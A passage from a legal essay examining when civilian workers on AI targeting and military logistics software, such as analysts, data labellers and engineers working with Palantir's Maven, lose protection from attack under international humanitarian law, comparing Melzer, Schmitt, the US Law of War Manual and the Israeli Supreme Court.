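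In a 2005 article, before the ICRC finished its work, Schmitt suggested asking how critical an act is to the direct application of violence against the enemy. The idea won considerable but not universal support at the meetings. Under this test, collecting tactical intelligence on the battlefield would count as direct participation, as would preparing an aircraft for a specific combat mission. Collecting and analysing strategic intelligence generally would not count, nor would an aircraft's scheduled depot maintenance. Melzer's own account of the woman at the building comes close to this test, because it depends on how important her information was to the attack.

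As Bosch recounts, Melzer answered that Schmitt's version of the "integral part" rule would cover any act with a causal link to the harm, "no matter how far removed". He also found no sign that states accept it as law, and predicted it would lead to broad targeting policies "prone to error, arbitrariness, and abuse".

The first of these charges is overstated, because Schmitt explicitly protects factory workers and people who only finance a cause. But he invites it by arguing at the end of his article that participation should extend "as far up and downstream as there is a causal link". The warning about abuse is stronger, and it applies to a test of criticality too. The party that judges how critical an enemy civilian's work is will usually be the party that wants to attack that civilian, and it has room to reach the answer it prefers because criticality is a matter of degree. Melzer's rule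 reduces this problem by requiring the attacker to identify a concrete operation to which the act belongs, although the attacker still decides what is "integral".

They also disagree about unclear cases. Melzer would presume that the person is protected. Schmitt would treat the person as participating directly, arguing that someone who chose to come close to the fighting should bear the risk. He believes this would encourage civilians to stay away and so protect the population as a whole. That depends on civilians knowing where the grey area begins, which is doubtful because experts could not agree on it after five meetings.

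### The Pentagon's manual

The Pentagon issued its *Law of War Manual* in 2015 and updated it for the third time in 2023. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, quotes its central standard from the 2016 version, under which direct participation includes not only combat but also acts that "effectively and substantially" contribute to an adversary's ability to "conduct or sustain combat operations". The word "sustain" is the main difference from Melzer, who excludes work that merely maintains the capacity to fight. Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer, prefers the American approach but asks how broadly the word could be read.

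Section 5.8.3 of the Manual does not set cumulative tests. It lists considerations that may be relevant, depending on the context:

- how far the act harms the enemy, including whether the harm would have occurred without it
- how closely the act is connected to the hostilities, for instance in time, in place or through a link to military operations
- whether its specific purpose is to advance one party's war aims at the other's expense
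- how much military significance it has, including whether it is worth as much to the war effort as acts that people commonly regard as direct participation
- whether it is traditionally military work, including whether it involves decisions about the use of combat power

Some of the considerations on the American list give weight to things that Melzer largely sets aside. He rejects whether harm would have occurred without the act as a test of directness, and he does not think contractors lose their civilian status merely because they do jobs that soldiers used to do. On the American list, a contractor's importance and the military character of the job both count towards direct participation.

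The Manual's examples are less sweeping than its general standard. It classifies relaying information for immediate use in an air strike and delivering ammunition to the front line as direct participation, but not working in a munitions factory far from military operations or buying war bonds. The hard cases fall between these examples, and a lawyer weighing the considerations could decide them either way. This gives commanders flexibility but makes it difficult for a civilian to know in advance how the United States would classify a particular job.

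The Manual has moved closer to Melzer on doubt. Krebsbach quotes its earlier position that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) describes the latest update as a reversal of that long-standing view. In announcing the update, the Department of Defense referred to a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The presumption helps most when the facts are uncertain, so it may not help a civilian much if the attacker knows exactly what that civilian does and considers it direct participation.

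Krebsbach defends the broad American approach on grounds of fairness between states and armed groups. An enemy may attack a state's supply sergeant at any time, but under Melzer's approach someone doing the same job for an insurgent group would generally keep civilian protection. Krebsbach would treat people as combatants if they formally or continuously perform functions for an armed group that soldiers would ordinarily perform for a state.

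That argument is about insurgents. If states applied it to one another's contractors, much of the civilian workforce behind a modern army would become targetable, because soldiers once did so many of its jobs. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) raises a related objection. It traces the broad readings to the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the typical case was a civilian who built or planted improvised bombs, and argues that those readings now threaten to make enormous numbers of ordinary people lawful targets.

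On October 22, 2022, several civilians in southern Ukraine saw a Russian cruise missile overhead, pointed their phones at it and pressed a button in an app called ePPO. The app calculated the missile's path, and within two to seven seconds the information was available to air-defence stations, which shot the missile down.

Hathaway and colleagues want the United States and other states to reconsider the broad approach. But a narrower test of directness might not protect these users at the moment they press the button. Shooting down a missile is legally an attack, and the users sent tactical information to the forces that carried it out, much as the woman did when she revealed the troops' position. How long they remain exposed to attack afterwards may matter more to them than which test of causation applies.

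### The Israeli Supreme Court's judgment

In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the government's policy of killing suspected militants in targeted strikes. It required a separate assessment of each case rather than approving or banning the policy as a whole. It treated the militants as civilians who could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, so it had to decide what taking a direct part means.

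Schmitt quotes the court's examples of direct and indirect participation. A person takes a direct part by operating weapons that unlawful combatants use, supervising their operation or servicing them, at any distance from the battlefield. So does a person who transports such combatants to or from the fighting. The court also included people who order such acts and people who volunteer as human shields to support a terrorist organisation. Melzer notes that it also included a driver who takes ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. Someone who sells food or medicine, gives money or general logistical help, spreads propaganda or provides general strategic analysis takes only an indirect part.

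The court takes an unusually broad view of intelligence, counting anyone who collects it on the army as a direct participant, whether it concerns the hostilities "or beyond those issues". Melzer looks for a link to a specific operation, and even Schmitt's criticality test generally leaves out strategic intelligence. The court does exclude general strategic analysis, with the odd result that a person who gathers facts about an army may be a lawful target while the analyst who draws broad conclusions from them is not.

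In the later *Strugar* case (2008), the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew the line elsewhere. It listed transmitting military information "for the immediate use of a belligerent" as direct participation, and gathering and transmitting military information, without that qualification, as indirect. It also considered advice on the correct maintenance of weapons indirect, although the Israeli court counted servicing them as direct. The tribunal's distinction on intelligence fits Melzer's approach better. It also makes more sense, because most information about an army never leads to an attack.

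The Israeli judgment drew on Schmitt's earlier writing, including his argument for resolving grey areas in favour of direct participation, which helps explain why it goes further than Melzer. It binds only Israeli authorities, and it concerned armed groups, whose members have no right to fight and might not wear uniforms. Its examples are therefore an uncertain guide to how one state should treat another's contractors.

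### When protection ends and returns

Melzer extends the loss of protection beyond the hostile act to preparation, travel to the place of action and the return, provided each is an integral part of the operation. Travel counts once the person sets out to carry out a specific operation. The return ends when the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by storing the weapon and going back to other activities.

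Civilians who take part remotely don't travel to and from an attack, so Melzer limits their direct participation to the act itself and any preparation that is integral to it. If a civilian's only hostile act is to send target coordinates from an office, then under this reading the enemy may attack them during that work but not during the drive home. The enemy may not learn who the civilian was until they are protected from attack again.

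A civilian can lose and regain protection repeatedly, which critics call the "revolving door". They argue that it favours a person who farms by day and fights by night over soldiers, who are targets at all hours. Melzer answers that the revolving door is an intended part of the law, because a civilian's past acts do not reliably predict future ones and the civilian poses no military threat between them. During those intervals the other side may still arrest the person, but it may use force only under the rules that govern policing or self-defence.

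Bill Boothby, who also took part in the expert meetings, proposes an alternative. According to Bosch, Boothby reads "participate" as able to cover a series of activities over a period. Someone who takes part persistently would then lose protection for the entire period, including the intervals between activities, whether or not they belong to an armed group. Melzer objects that Boothby offers no reliable way to tell persistent participation from sporadic participation. Soldiers would have to infer a person's history and intentions, often from poor information, before attacking someone who was doing nothing hostile at the time.

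Under the American manual, which is closer to Boothby's view, civilians who engage in a pattern of direct participation do not regain protection between acts. The Israeli court reached a similar result for a person who has joined a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between, because it regarded each rest as preparation for the next act. It held that a civilian who takes part once or sporadically and then breaks away regains protection. The Israeli government had accepted Article 51(3) as customary law except for the words "for such time", but the court held that the whole provision was customary.

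Repetition can also matter on Melzer's reading, through the concept of a continuous combat function. People who have one, whether in an armed group or as a state's contractors, have no protection from attack until they give it up. Suppose a company's employee passes target coordinates to attacking forces every working day, on the army's instructions. If that work is direct participation, Melzer might treat the employee as a member of the armed forces, whereas the Americans could point to the pattern of repeated participation. Either way, the enemy could attack the employee at night as well as during the shift. The revolving door mainly protects people who participate occasionally, such as someone who reports a single missile.

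### How the readings compare

The four readings agree on many cases at either extreme. They differ most over intelligence not tied to a specific operation, supplies for attacks that are likely but not yet planned, and experts of exceptional military value.

| Reading | Intelligence | Supply | Weapons design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melzer | Direct if it is tactical and goes to attacking forces, or if someone gathers it for a specific hostile act | Direct for delivery to an active firing position or loading for a particular mission; indirect for general stocks | Indirect unless integral to a specific operation |
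| Schmitt | Tactical intelligence is direct even if others must still process it; strategic intelligence generally is not | Also direct for bomb components or assembly when attacks are planned or almost certain to follow soon | Direct only if integral to specific or fairly imminent operations |
| US *Law of War Manual* | Direct if it is of immediate use in combat; otherwise depends on the listed considerations | Direct for deliveries to the front; indirect for distant factory work | Depends on military significance and closeness to operations |
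| Israeli Supreme Court | Direct for collecting intelligence on the army; indirect for general strategic analysis | Direct for driving ammunition to the place of use; indirect for food, medicine and general logistics | Not among its examples, though servicing weapons in use is direct |

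## Intelligence fusion and target nomination: which civilian workers take part

Of the five civilians whose work contributed to the strike, four helped find the launcher. The contract analyst clearly took a direct part in hostilities, and the home engineer clearly did not. Whether the labeller did depends on what happens to his labels. The hardest case is the headquarters engineer, who improved a detector that will be used in many other strikes.

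### The contract analyst

The analyst takes a direct part in hostilities when he confirms that the shape under the trees is a launcher and sends its coordinates to the strike cell. The likely harm is the loss of the launcher and its crew. His work is part of a concrete operation because the information goes to forces that are preparing to attack, and he knows which side he is helping. The ICRC guidance lists "transmitting tactical targeting information for an attack" among the acts that can cause enough harm to qualify. His participation is direct even if someone else decides whether to fire, as it was for the woman who revealed the position of troops in a building.

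*International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a study for the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, describes two situations in which sharing information may cause harm directly. In one, a civilian supplies exact coordinates for a specific military objective as part of a coordinated attack on it. In the other, the civilian's information is the main basis for an attack that soon follows. The analyst's message fits both descriptions, and the approaches of Schmitt, the American manual and the Israeli Supreme Court would all lead to the same result.

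On Melzer's reading, an analyst who surveys where the enemy has hidden launchers over the past year is doing ordinary intelligence work, because no particular attack depends on the survey. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a wider view. It treats gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own forces as an unambiguous case of direct participation. Mačák (2023) calls this overbroad in *Will the centre hold?*, citing official French and German positions that, like Melzer's, refer to tactical information for an attack.

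Whether an analyst takes part by nominating a target likewise depends on whether his work belongs to a particular operation. If he proposes a building for a target folder that staff may study for months, he does not take part, because there is no operation yet. If he proposes a launcher for a strike that night, he takes part even if the officer then rejects the target, because the ICRC guidance requires only that harm be likely. If he instead reports that the image shows a lorry, he does not take part, because his report makes an attack less likely and harms nobody.

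Civilians who fuse intelligence may or may not be taking part in targeting. A civilian who decides that a new radar detection belongs to the launcher the strike cell is following helps determine where the missile goes, which puts her in the same position as the analyst. A colleague who maintains the underlying map database is supporting a general capability.

### The home engineer and the labeller

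The home engineer fails the tests of direct causation and belligerent nexus. She did her research and design work months before anyone planned the strike, and the model was meant for general use, including by farms and hospitals. Greipl and colleagues consider a harder case, that of people who make and sell malware. They compare these people to munitions workers and conclude that neither group takes a direct part in hostilities. They say the same of employees who look for unknown software flaws, even if their company shares the flaws with a party to the war. If people who make malware keep their protection, it is hard to see how the engineer could lose hers for designing a general image-recognition model.

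The main threat to a civilian AI researcher's protection from attack comes from legal interpretations that give weight to a person's importance. After Israel targeted Iranian nuclear scientists in Operation Rising Lion in 2025, Schmitt argued that the military significance of an activity is central to judging causation, and that such scientists may therefore be lawful targets. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, reports and rejects this argument in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). She objects that the same logic would expose to attack any specialist whose expertise was critical to a state's targeting. An enemy could make that claim about a few leading AI researchers without identifying any operation they had joined.

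The labeller is closer to the war, because his images come from the war zone and are used to train a military detector. But when he draws a box around a vehicle and marks it "launcher", nobody has yet planned the strike that the detector will later assist. He contributes to the detector much as a factory worker contributes to a shell, and on Melzer's reading he keeps his protection from attack. A lawyer could stretch the American manual's general standard, an effective and substantial contribution to the enemy's ability to fight, to cover him. However, the manual's own example of the distant munitions worker suggests that the standard does not extend to him.

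"Labelling" can also mean a very different task. Suppose the detector gives a low-confidence result for an image that a drone took two minutes ago. The software sends the image to a labeller, who judges whether it shows a launcher, and his answer goes straight to the strike cell. He is then doing the analyst's job, even if his contract describes it as labelling.

A labeller may not know that his answers will serve a strike. Melzer's exception for people who are totally unaware of their role would protect him if he believed he was sorting pictures for a traffic study. This is realistic, since Mačák cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report about an app that used unwitting people abroad to gather intelligence. But a labeller who sees military vehicles all day on a defence company's platform can hardly be totally unaware of the purpose, even if nobody has explained it to him and he doesn't know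 which strike his answers will serve.

States also disagree about how much a participant's state of mind matters. Mačák quotes German federal prosecutors, who in 2010 closed a case about an air strike on fuel tankers. They held that participation does not depend on a person's will, because people lose protection when they objectively pose a military threat. Danish and Norwegian military manuals take intent into account. The German view strengthens an attacker's argument that the deceived labeller has lost protection, although a view about will may not settle cases where someone lacks knowledge.

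### One detector and thousands of strikes

The headquarters engineer adjusts the detector to the enemy's camouflage so that one side can find and destroy the other's launchers. The likely harm and the link to the conflict are both clear, which leaves causation. The difficulty arises in five steps:

1. On Melzer's reading, a contribution to a joint effort is direct only if it is an integral part of a specific operation that directly causes the harm.
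2. The engineer tunes the detector once, and her settings then affect every alert.
3. Those alerts may contribute to thousands of strikes. US Central Command claims to have hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Department of War Using Palantir AI to Pick Targets in Iran*, and a single system could serve much of a campaign on that scale.
4. When she finishes, she does not know what those strikes will be. For most of them, nobody does.
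5. Her work therefore contributes to all of the strikes without belonging to any one of them.

If these premises are right, it seems that either her work is general capacity-building, however close she sits to the officers who order the strikes, or the term "specific operation" has to cover an entire campaign.

### If tuning is capacity-building

The first option protects most civilian technology workers and fits the comparison with munitions workers. Oddly, though, it removes protection from an analyst who confirms one launcher but not from an engineer whose new setting adds 200 vehicles to the analysts' queue.

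Automation would make this stranger. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of the American company Palantir's software can be automated so that a human approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. If an officer gives the approval, the civilian analyst's job disappears and the engineers' work matters more. A state could then rely on civilians for more of its targeting while fewer of them took a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt has this kind of result in mind when he argues that no state likely to go to war would accept rules that seriously endanger its military success or survival.

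Leaving the engineer protected puts the enemy at less of a military disadvantage than this suggests. The enemy can often lawfully attack the headquarters where she works. Killing her would also do little to stop the strikes her settings already support, because the detector keeps working without her. Greipl and colleagues discuss a similar problem with cyber operations that take effect after a delay. They say many people would limit a civilian's loss of protection to the period when that civilian controls the operation's deployment or effects. An engineer who has handed over a finished version of the detector no longer has that control.

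The comparison with munitions workers is weaker when an engineer keeps changing the detector during the fighting, because a shell is finished when it leaves the factory. If aircraft cannot find launchers under a new type of netting and the engineer adjusts the detector so that they can, she is solving a targeting problem that arose in combat, which a munitions worker never does.

### If the campaign is the operation

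If the whole campaign counted as one operation, she would be taking part in it, but so would many people whom Melzer considers protected, such as the driver who takes ammunition to a port. Workers at a factory that fills an order for one campaign would also be at risk.

The loss of protection would also last much longer. A campaign may continue for months, and an engineer who was participating throughout could be targeted at home while she slept, with her family nearby. Melzer's objection to Boothby applies here too, because the enemy could attack her while she was doing nothing hostile.

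Supporters of the wider reading could limit it to people who work on targeting software. That would exclude the drivers and factory workers, but the limit would then depend on how important the work is to killing rather than on whether it is part of an operation. This would repeat Schmitt's criticality test and leave attackers the same room to decide in their own favour.

### Palantir's staff and Melzer's trainer

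In an article published in July 2026, Keskin Kalyon applies the ICRC's tests to employees of Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system to the US military. She considers only employees in states that were already parties to the war with Iran. Her evidence about their work is limited because Palantir does not fully disclose its internal structure. However, the company is known for its "forward deployed" engineers, civilians who help customers install and configure its software.

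She concludes that most Palantir employees remain protected. Engineers who work on general AI infrastructure, data scientists who specialise in general intelligence and human resources staff are typically too remote from any operation, unlike people who supply tactical information for specific operations. In her view, engineers who help operate Maven or Gotham, another Palantir system, within the campaign against Iran fall between these groups. She thinks such an engineer may be taking part in a predetermined operation, "namely the ongoing US targeting campaign", without knowing which strikes will follow.

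To support this, Keskin Kalyon relies on an example from Melzer's 2010 reply to his critics. An instructor who prepares someone for a predetermined hostile act takes a direct part in hostilities even without knowing exactly when or where the act will happen. She argues that the same should apply to an engineer who does not know the details of future strikes.

In Melzer's example, somebody has already decided on the hostile act, and the instructor does not know some of the details. But when an engineer configures targeting software for a campaign, nobody has yet planned most of the later strikes, so neither the engineer nor anyone else can know their details.

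The fact that a campaign is predetermined, which Keskin Kalyon could cite in reply, does not by itself make preparing for it direct participation. An army also trains its wartime recruits for a predetermined campaign, and Melzer treats general training as indirect participation. If the existence of a campaign were enough, every civilian instructor at a wartime training camp would become a lawful target. The example does support the more limited conclusion that an engineer who prepares the software for a raid that commanders have already ordered could take a direct part without being told the hour or the place.

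Her conclusion is narrower than the argument that leads to it, and easier to defend. She concludes that people lose protection if they operate the systems to provide real-time tactical intelligence that is integral to concrete military operations, and only while they are doing so. That covers the contract analyst, and perhaps an engineer who keeps the software running during a strike, but not an engineer who configures Maven days before anyone plans the strikes.

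### An operation smaller than a campaign

Melzer's example of civilians who load bombs onto an aircraft suggests that an operation can be larger than one strike and much smaller than a campaign. The crew has no target yet, but the mission already has an aircraft and a task.

The headquarters engineer's position changes with her tasks. If she spends the evening adjusting the detector to one valley because commanders have ordered a dawn raid on the air defences there, she resembles the bomb loaders and takes a direct part in hostilities. The same is true if she repairs the detector while the aircraft are on their way. If she adapts it to the country's terrain and the enemy's usual camouflage, for whatever strikes may follow, she resembles the munitions worker. Her work on the detector that found the launcher was of this second kind, so on Melzer's reading she was protected while she did it.

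This answer becomes harder to apply as strikes become more frequent. In an intensive air campaign some operation is always under way, and a new setting may affect it within seconds, so an attacker could connect almost any adjustment to a strike that soon followed. To prevent this, the engineer's work should count as participation only if she did it for a particular operation, as when the strike cell asks her to fix a problem before a mission, and not merely because an operation later benefited. A daily update prepared for that day's approved target list probably meets this condition, while a monthly update for general accuracy probably does not. Melzer's guidance does not settle where the line falls between them.

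The rival readings would probably treat her less favourably:

- Schmitt would include people who assemble bombs when their use is almost certain to follow soon, and a newly tuned detector may be in use within minutes.
- An American lawyer could point to her place beside the military staff, her work's connection to current operations and its military value.
- The Israeli court counted people who service weapons in use, at any distance. A detector is not itself a weapon, but the court might not have cared much about the difference.

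An enemy applies its own reading of the law to a civilian worker, whatever her government believes. If an enemy used the Pentagon's standard against American contractors, the United States would find it hard to call that standard unlawful.

Greipl and colleagues conclude that company employees who defend military networks against cyber operations could be taking a direct part in hostilities. A technician who fights off an intrusion into the detector's server during a raid might therefore be a clearer participant than the engineer who made the detector effective. Experts disagree about routine security. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that maintaining even passive defences for military systems would qualify, reasoning that strengthening one side weakens the other. Mačák replies that munitions workers also strengthen their side, yet nearly everyone agrees that they are protected.

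### Eighteen companies on a list

On March 31, 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named eighteen companies as targets. Its statement, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), described American technology and AI companies as "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". The IRGC told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces immediately and people living within a kilometre to move to safety, according to Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026).

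Most of the companies were American technology firms, among them Palantir, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. The full list, as published by JOE, also included the bank JP Morgan, Boeing, General Electric and two firms based in the United Arab Emirates, G42 and Spire Solutions.

The factual claim had some basis for Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a Pentagon official who described how Maven combined data on enemy positions and identified the American unit best placed to strike a given target. But the official described the software's role, not that of any particular employee. Keskin Kalyon accepts that Palantir's defence contracts and its chief executive's statements might demonstrate a belligerent nexus for the company as a whole. She considers it legally problematic to attribute that nexus to every employee, and gives the example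 of someone who maintains civilian healthcare systems that use Palantir's software.

The reasoning fails at an earlier step for JP Morgan. Melzer treats financing a war as indirect participation, so even proof that the bank had lent money to every arms manufacturer in America would not make its staff lawful targets.

The statement also ties the timing of the attacks to retaliation rather than to anyone's participation. The IRGC said that, from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, it would destroy the companies' units "in exchange for each terror act in Iran". Greipl and colleagues stress that losing protection is not a punishment. A new assassination in Tehran does not make a payroll clerk in Dubai a participant, and an employee who ignores the warning and stays at work does not lose protection by doing so.

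A person's employer is weak evidence that they are directly participating in hostilities. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and 100 of them do work that amounts to direct participation for six hours a day. On average, 25 are taking part at any moment, or about 0.6 percent of the staff. An attacker who knew only that someone worked there would almost always be wrong to treat that person as a lawful target. The attacker may have better grounds for striking one of the company's buildings, but that depends on the legal test for objects. In November 2026 a senior Iranian official, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened US-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

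### What the enemy can know about one worker

An attacker has to find out what an individual is doing, not just which company employs them. The home engineer and the headquarters engineer may have the same employer and job title. The headquarters engineer's status may also change between the afternoon and the evening, even if she stays at the same desk and uses the same program.

Keskin Kalyon cites Jonathan Horowitz, a legal adviser at the ICRC, who notes that some technology specialists harm one side's military operations without realising it, while others do work specifically designed to cause such harm. Only the second group satisfies the belligerent nexus test, but a party to the war may be unable to tell the two groups apart. Greipl and colleagues show that the specialists may be equally uncertain. Staff who protect an electricity company's network, for example, may not know whether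 an intruder is a criminal or an enemy military unit.

The protection for unaware workers is fragile. As Mačák notes, the ICRC's decisive question is whether conduct can reasonably be perceived as designed to support one side by directly harming the other. To an observer, a deceived labeller who answers questions about live images looks exactly like one who understands them. The deceived labeller has a good legal claim to protection, but it depends on what he knew, which others cannot observe.

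The presumption of civilian protection in doubtful cases should help here. Greipl and colleagues apply it both to whether someone is a civilian and to whether a civilian is taking part. In their example, a soldier sees someone pointing a phone at troops. The person may be warning relatives or recording evidence of a crime, so the soldier must not just assume that the pictures are for the enemy. An engineer with a laptop inside a headquarters is more suspicious, but she too may be doing many things. On Melzer's reading, the attacker would need evidence that she was working for a particular operation at the time to overcome the presumption. Coordinates intercepted from the analyst's terminal could provide such evidence against him, but finding it against the engineer would probably require access to the company's internal messages.

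The Tallinn experts agreed on the ICRC's three tests but were divided over whether to presume that a civilian is not participating. If an attacker rejects that presumption, the engineer's protection depends on how cautious the attacker chooses to be.

Companies can reduce the confusion a little. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, warns that an aggressive adversary may argue that employees who refine AI models used to identify military targets are taking a direct part in hostilities. It advises companies to teach staff why certain tasks and public statements matter, to signal to potential adversaries that employees are not participating, and to consider publishing limits on what they will enable for government customers. This might help the home engineer, whose work is civilian in any case. Saying that the headquarters engineer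 is not participating would be risky, since on some evenings it could be false, and the enemy would have little reason to believe it anyway.

Greipl and colleagues recommend that states avoid, where feasible, using civilians for work that brings them close to hostilities. States that do so anyway should integrate those civilians into the armed forces or at least tell them about the risks and their obligations. Enlisting the headquarters engineer would make her a lawful target at all times, including during routine work, when Melzer would treat her as protected if she were a civilian. It would also give her a combatant's immunity from prosecution, and the enemy would have less reason to guess which of her civilian colleagues were fighting.

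## Logistics software: from moving supplies to choosing weapons

The fifth worker, the logistics contractor, runs a program that records where munitions and aircraft are, which is ordinary supply work. The program also assigned the missile and the aircraft for the strike on the launcher, which is a step in targeting. Most of the AI tools that armed forces use for logistics, meaning the movement, supply and repair of their forces, play no part in decisions about particular attacks, but a few now do.

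### From the repair depot to the guns

Software that predicts repairs is usually the furthest from any strike. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* describes an AI agent that an Army team is building for Anniston Army Depot, which will predict which equipment needs maintenance and make sure parts are available. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, already has nearly 200 AI bots running autonomously, as Konkel reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026).

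Forecasting ammunition use is somewhat closer to choosing weapons. In September 2026 the Army awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million to replace nine older systems with software that tracks ammunition from production to firing. Existing forecasts at lower levels often rely on assumptions and past trends instead of actual demand, according to an Army journal article cited in Army Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026).

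The war with Iran tested tools for moving supplies. US Transportation Command, which carries American troops and cargo around the world, sent aircraft through alternative airfields and spread out its fuel stores in advance. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that the command's leader, General Randall Reed, said "smart" systems helped his staff track supplies and develop options faster, which is a more modest claim than that AI chose the routes.

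The command also seated data scientists beside its operators, where they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the war. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes one that took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's flights and cargo, including late arrivals. Four or five people used to spend hours on the same summary. The apps ran on Maven, which American forces also use for targeting, and the data scientists could follow American attacks on the screens around them. But running on Maven, or being read in a room where attacks are on screen, does not make a list of late cargo flights part of an attack.

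Artillery ammunition is more closely connected to strikes. American gunners plan and control their fire with a system called AFATDS, which logs the rounds used in each mission. In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Payne and Tan (2026) describe how logistics planners at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps linked this log to a stock chart in Maven. The link was unstable in a May 2025 exercise but lasted throughout another in August. Planners could then watch stocks fall almost as soon as the guns fired, and a program from Rune Technologies used the same data to propose resupply plans.

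The corps also needs stock figures to choose targets. Its logistics staff had been collecting them by hand, just in time for the meetings where officers decide what to attack. Payne and Tan report a further plan to give the Maven application the corps uses to manage its targets tables of the munitions needed to hit a given target. They compare this to showing online shoppers the cost of an item before they buy it. Officers who see which munitions a target requires may choose a different target, as a shopper who sees a price may choose a different item.

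### Where supply meets the strike

Some companies sell software to help commanders make that choice. Smack Technologies, a Californian start-up, offers a program called Omega that generates plans for commanders to adjust. In *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026), its chief executive, Andy Markoff, says the aim is to determine which targets to strike and how to sequence the strikes over a month or two.

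Armed forces usually divide this work into two tasks, choosing a suitable weapon for each target and allocating the available weapons, aircraft and crews among the missions. CSET thinks that AI tools are unlikely to choose weapons reliably but are ideally suited to allocation. Its proposed system for planning air strikes, which does not yet exist, would use scheduling methods like those of FedEx, UPS and Amazon. The comparison is useful for the mathematics, but unlike a delivery company, which means to deliver every parcel, an air force that is short of weapons has to leave some targets out, so allocation can determine who is attacked.

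Maven already combines logistics with targeting. It ranks the aircraft and other units that could carry out a strike, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists time, distance and fuel among the factors users can compare. American officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons for attacks on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association.

Mathematicians call the underlying puzzle the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard version and applies it to defence against air attack. Each target *i* has a value *a*ᵢ, and each weapon of type *j* has a probability *p*ᵢⱼ of hitting it. The program chooses *x*ᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of each type to fire at each target, so as to maximise

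Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ]

without using more weapons of any type than the force has in stock. The product Π gives the chance that every weapon fired at a target misses, so the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one hits. If the program gives a target no weapon, nobody attacks that target. A single calculation thus chooses the weapons and, if there are too few of them, the targets too.

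Designers can separate the choice of target from the choice of weapon. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026), which also concerns air defence, treats target selection as a task that comes before weapon assignment. In such a system, officers can decide which target matters most before anyone checks the stock records.

### How a stock record can change the target

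Suppose a tool ranks two targets by multiplying each one's value by the best available chance of success. Target A has a value of 10. Missile X has a 0.9 chance of destroying it, and missile Y has a 0.5 chance. Target B has a value of 8, and only missile Y can reach it, with a 0.8 chance of destroying it.

| Stock record | Score of target A | Score of target B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in stock | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | A |
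| X unavailable | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | B |

A change in the stock record has put B first, although nobody has learned anything new about either target or changed their opinion of its importance. B would come first whenever the best available weapon had less than a 64 percent chance of success against A.

The effect can be larger than a change of order. If the force has one missile of each type, Norkin's formula assigns X to A and Y to B, for a total of 15.4. If the force has only one Y missile, the formula assigns that missile to B, and the force does not attack A.

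The record may also be wrong. Soldiers still enter the type and number of rounds into AFATDS by hand, which Payne and Tan recognise as a possible point of failure. CSET notes that supply reports from artillery units have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Someone who mistypes a stock code could therefore redirect an attack from one target to another without knowing that either exists.

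An enemy could do the same deliberately. General Reed has warned that adversaries may manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). In the example, an enemy might be able to protect target A by deleting missile X from the database, without having to hide the target.

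### Weapon choice and civilian harm

The choice of weapon also affects how many civilians an attack is likely to kill. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If they can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, they must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least.

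The tool in the example accounts for neither duty, because its score includes only value and chance of success. Suppose planners expect one civilian death if X strikes A and five if Y strikes B. When X disappears from the stock record, expected civilian deaths from the top-ranked attack rise from one to five, but the score does not reflect the increase.

Whether the officer may go ahead depends partly on why X is unavailable. If the force has none left, using X is not feasible. If staff have reserved the last few for another mission, or a ship will deliver more tomorrow, the officer may be able to release one or wait. If the record is wrong, X was available all along. A single "unavailable" label covers all these cases, so the officer can easily miss that there is a choice. A safer tool would show the reason and the attack it would have ranked first with X in stock.

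If an attack with Y would cause excessive civilian harm, the law prohibits it, even if Y is the only weapon the force has.

### Scarcity before software

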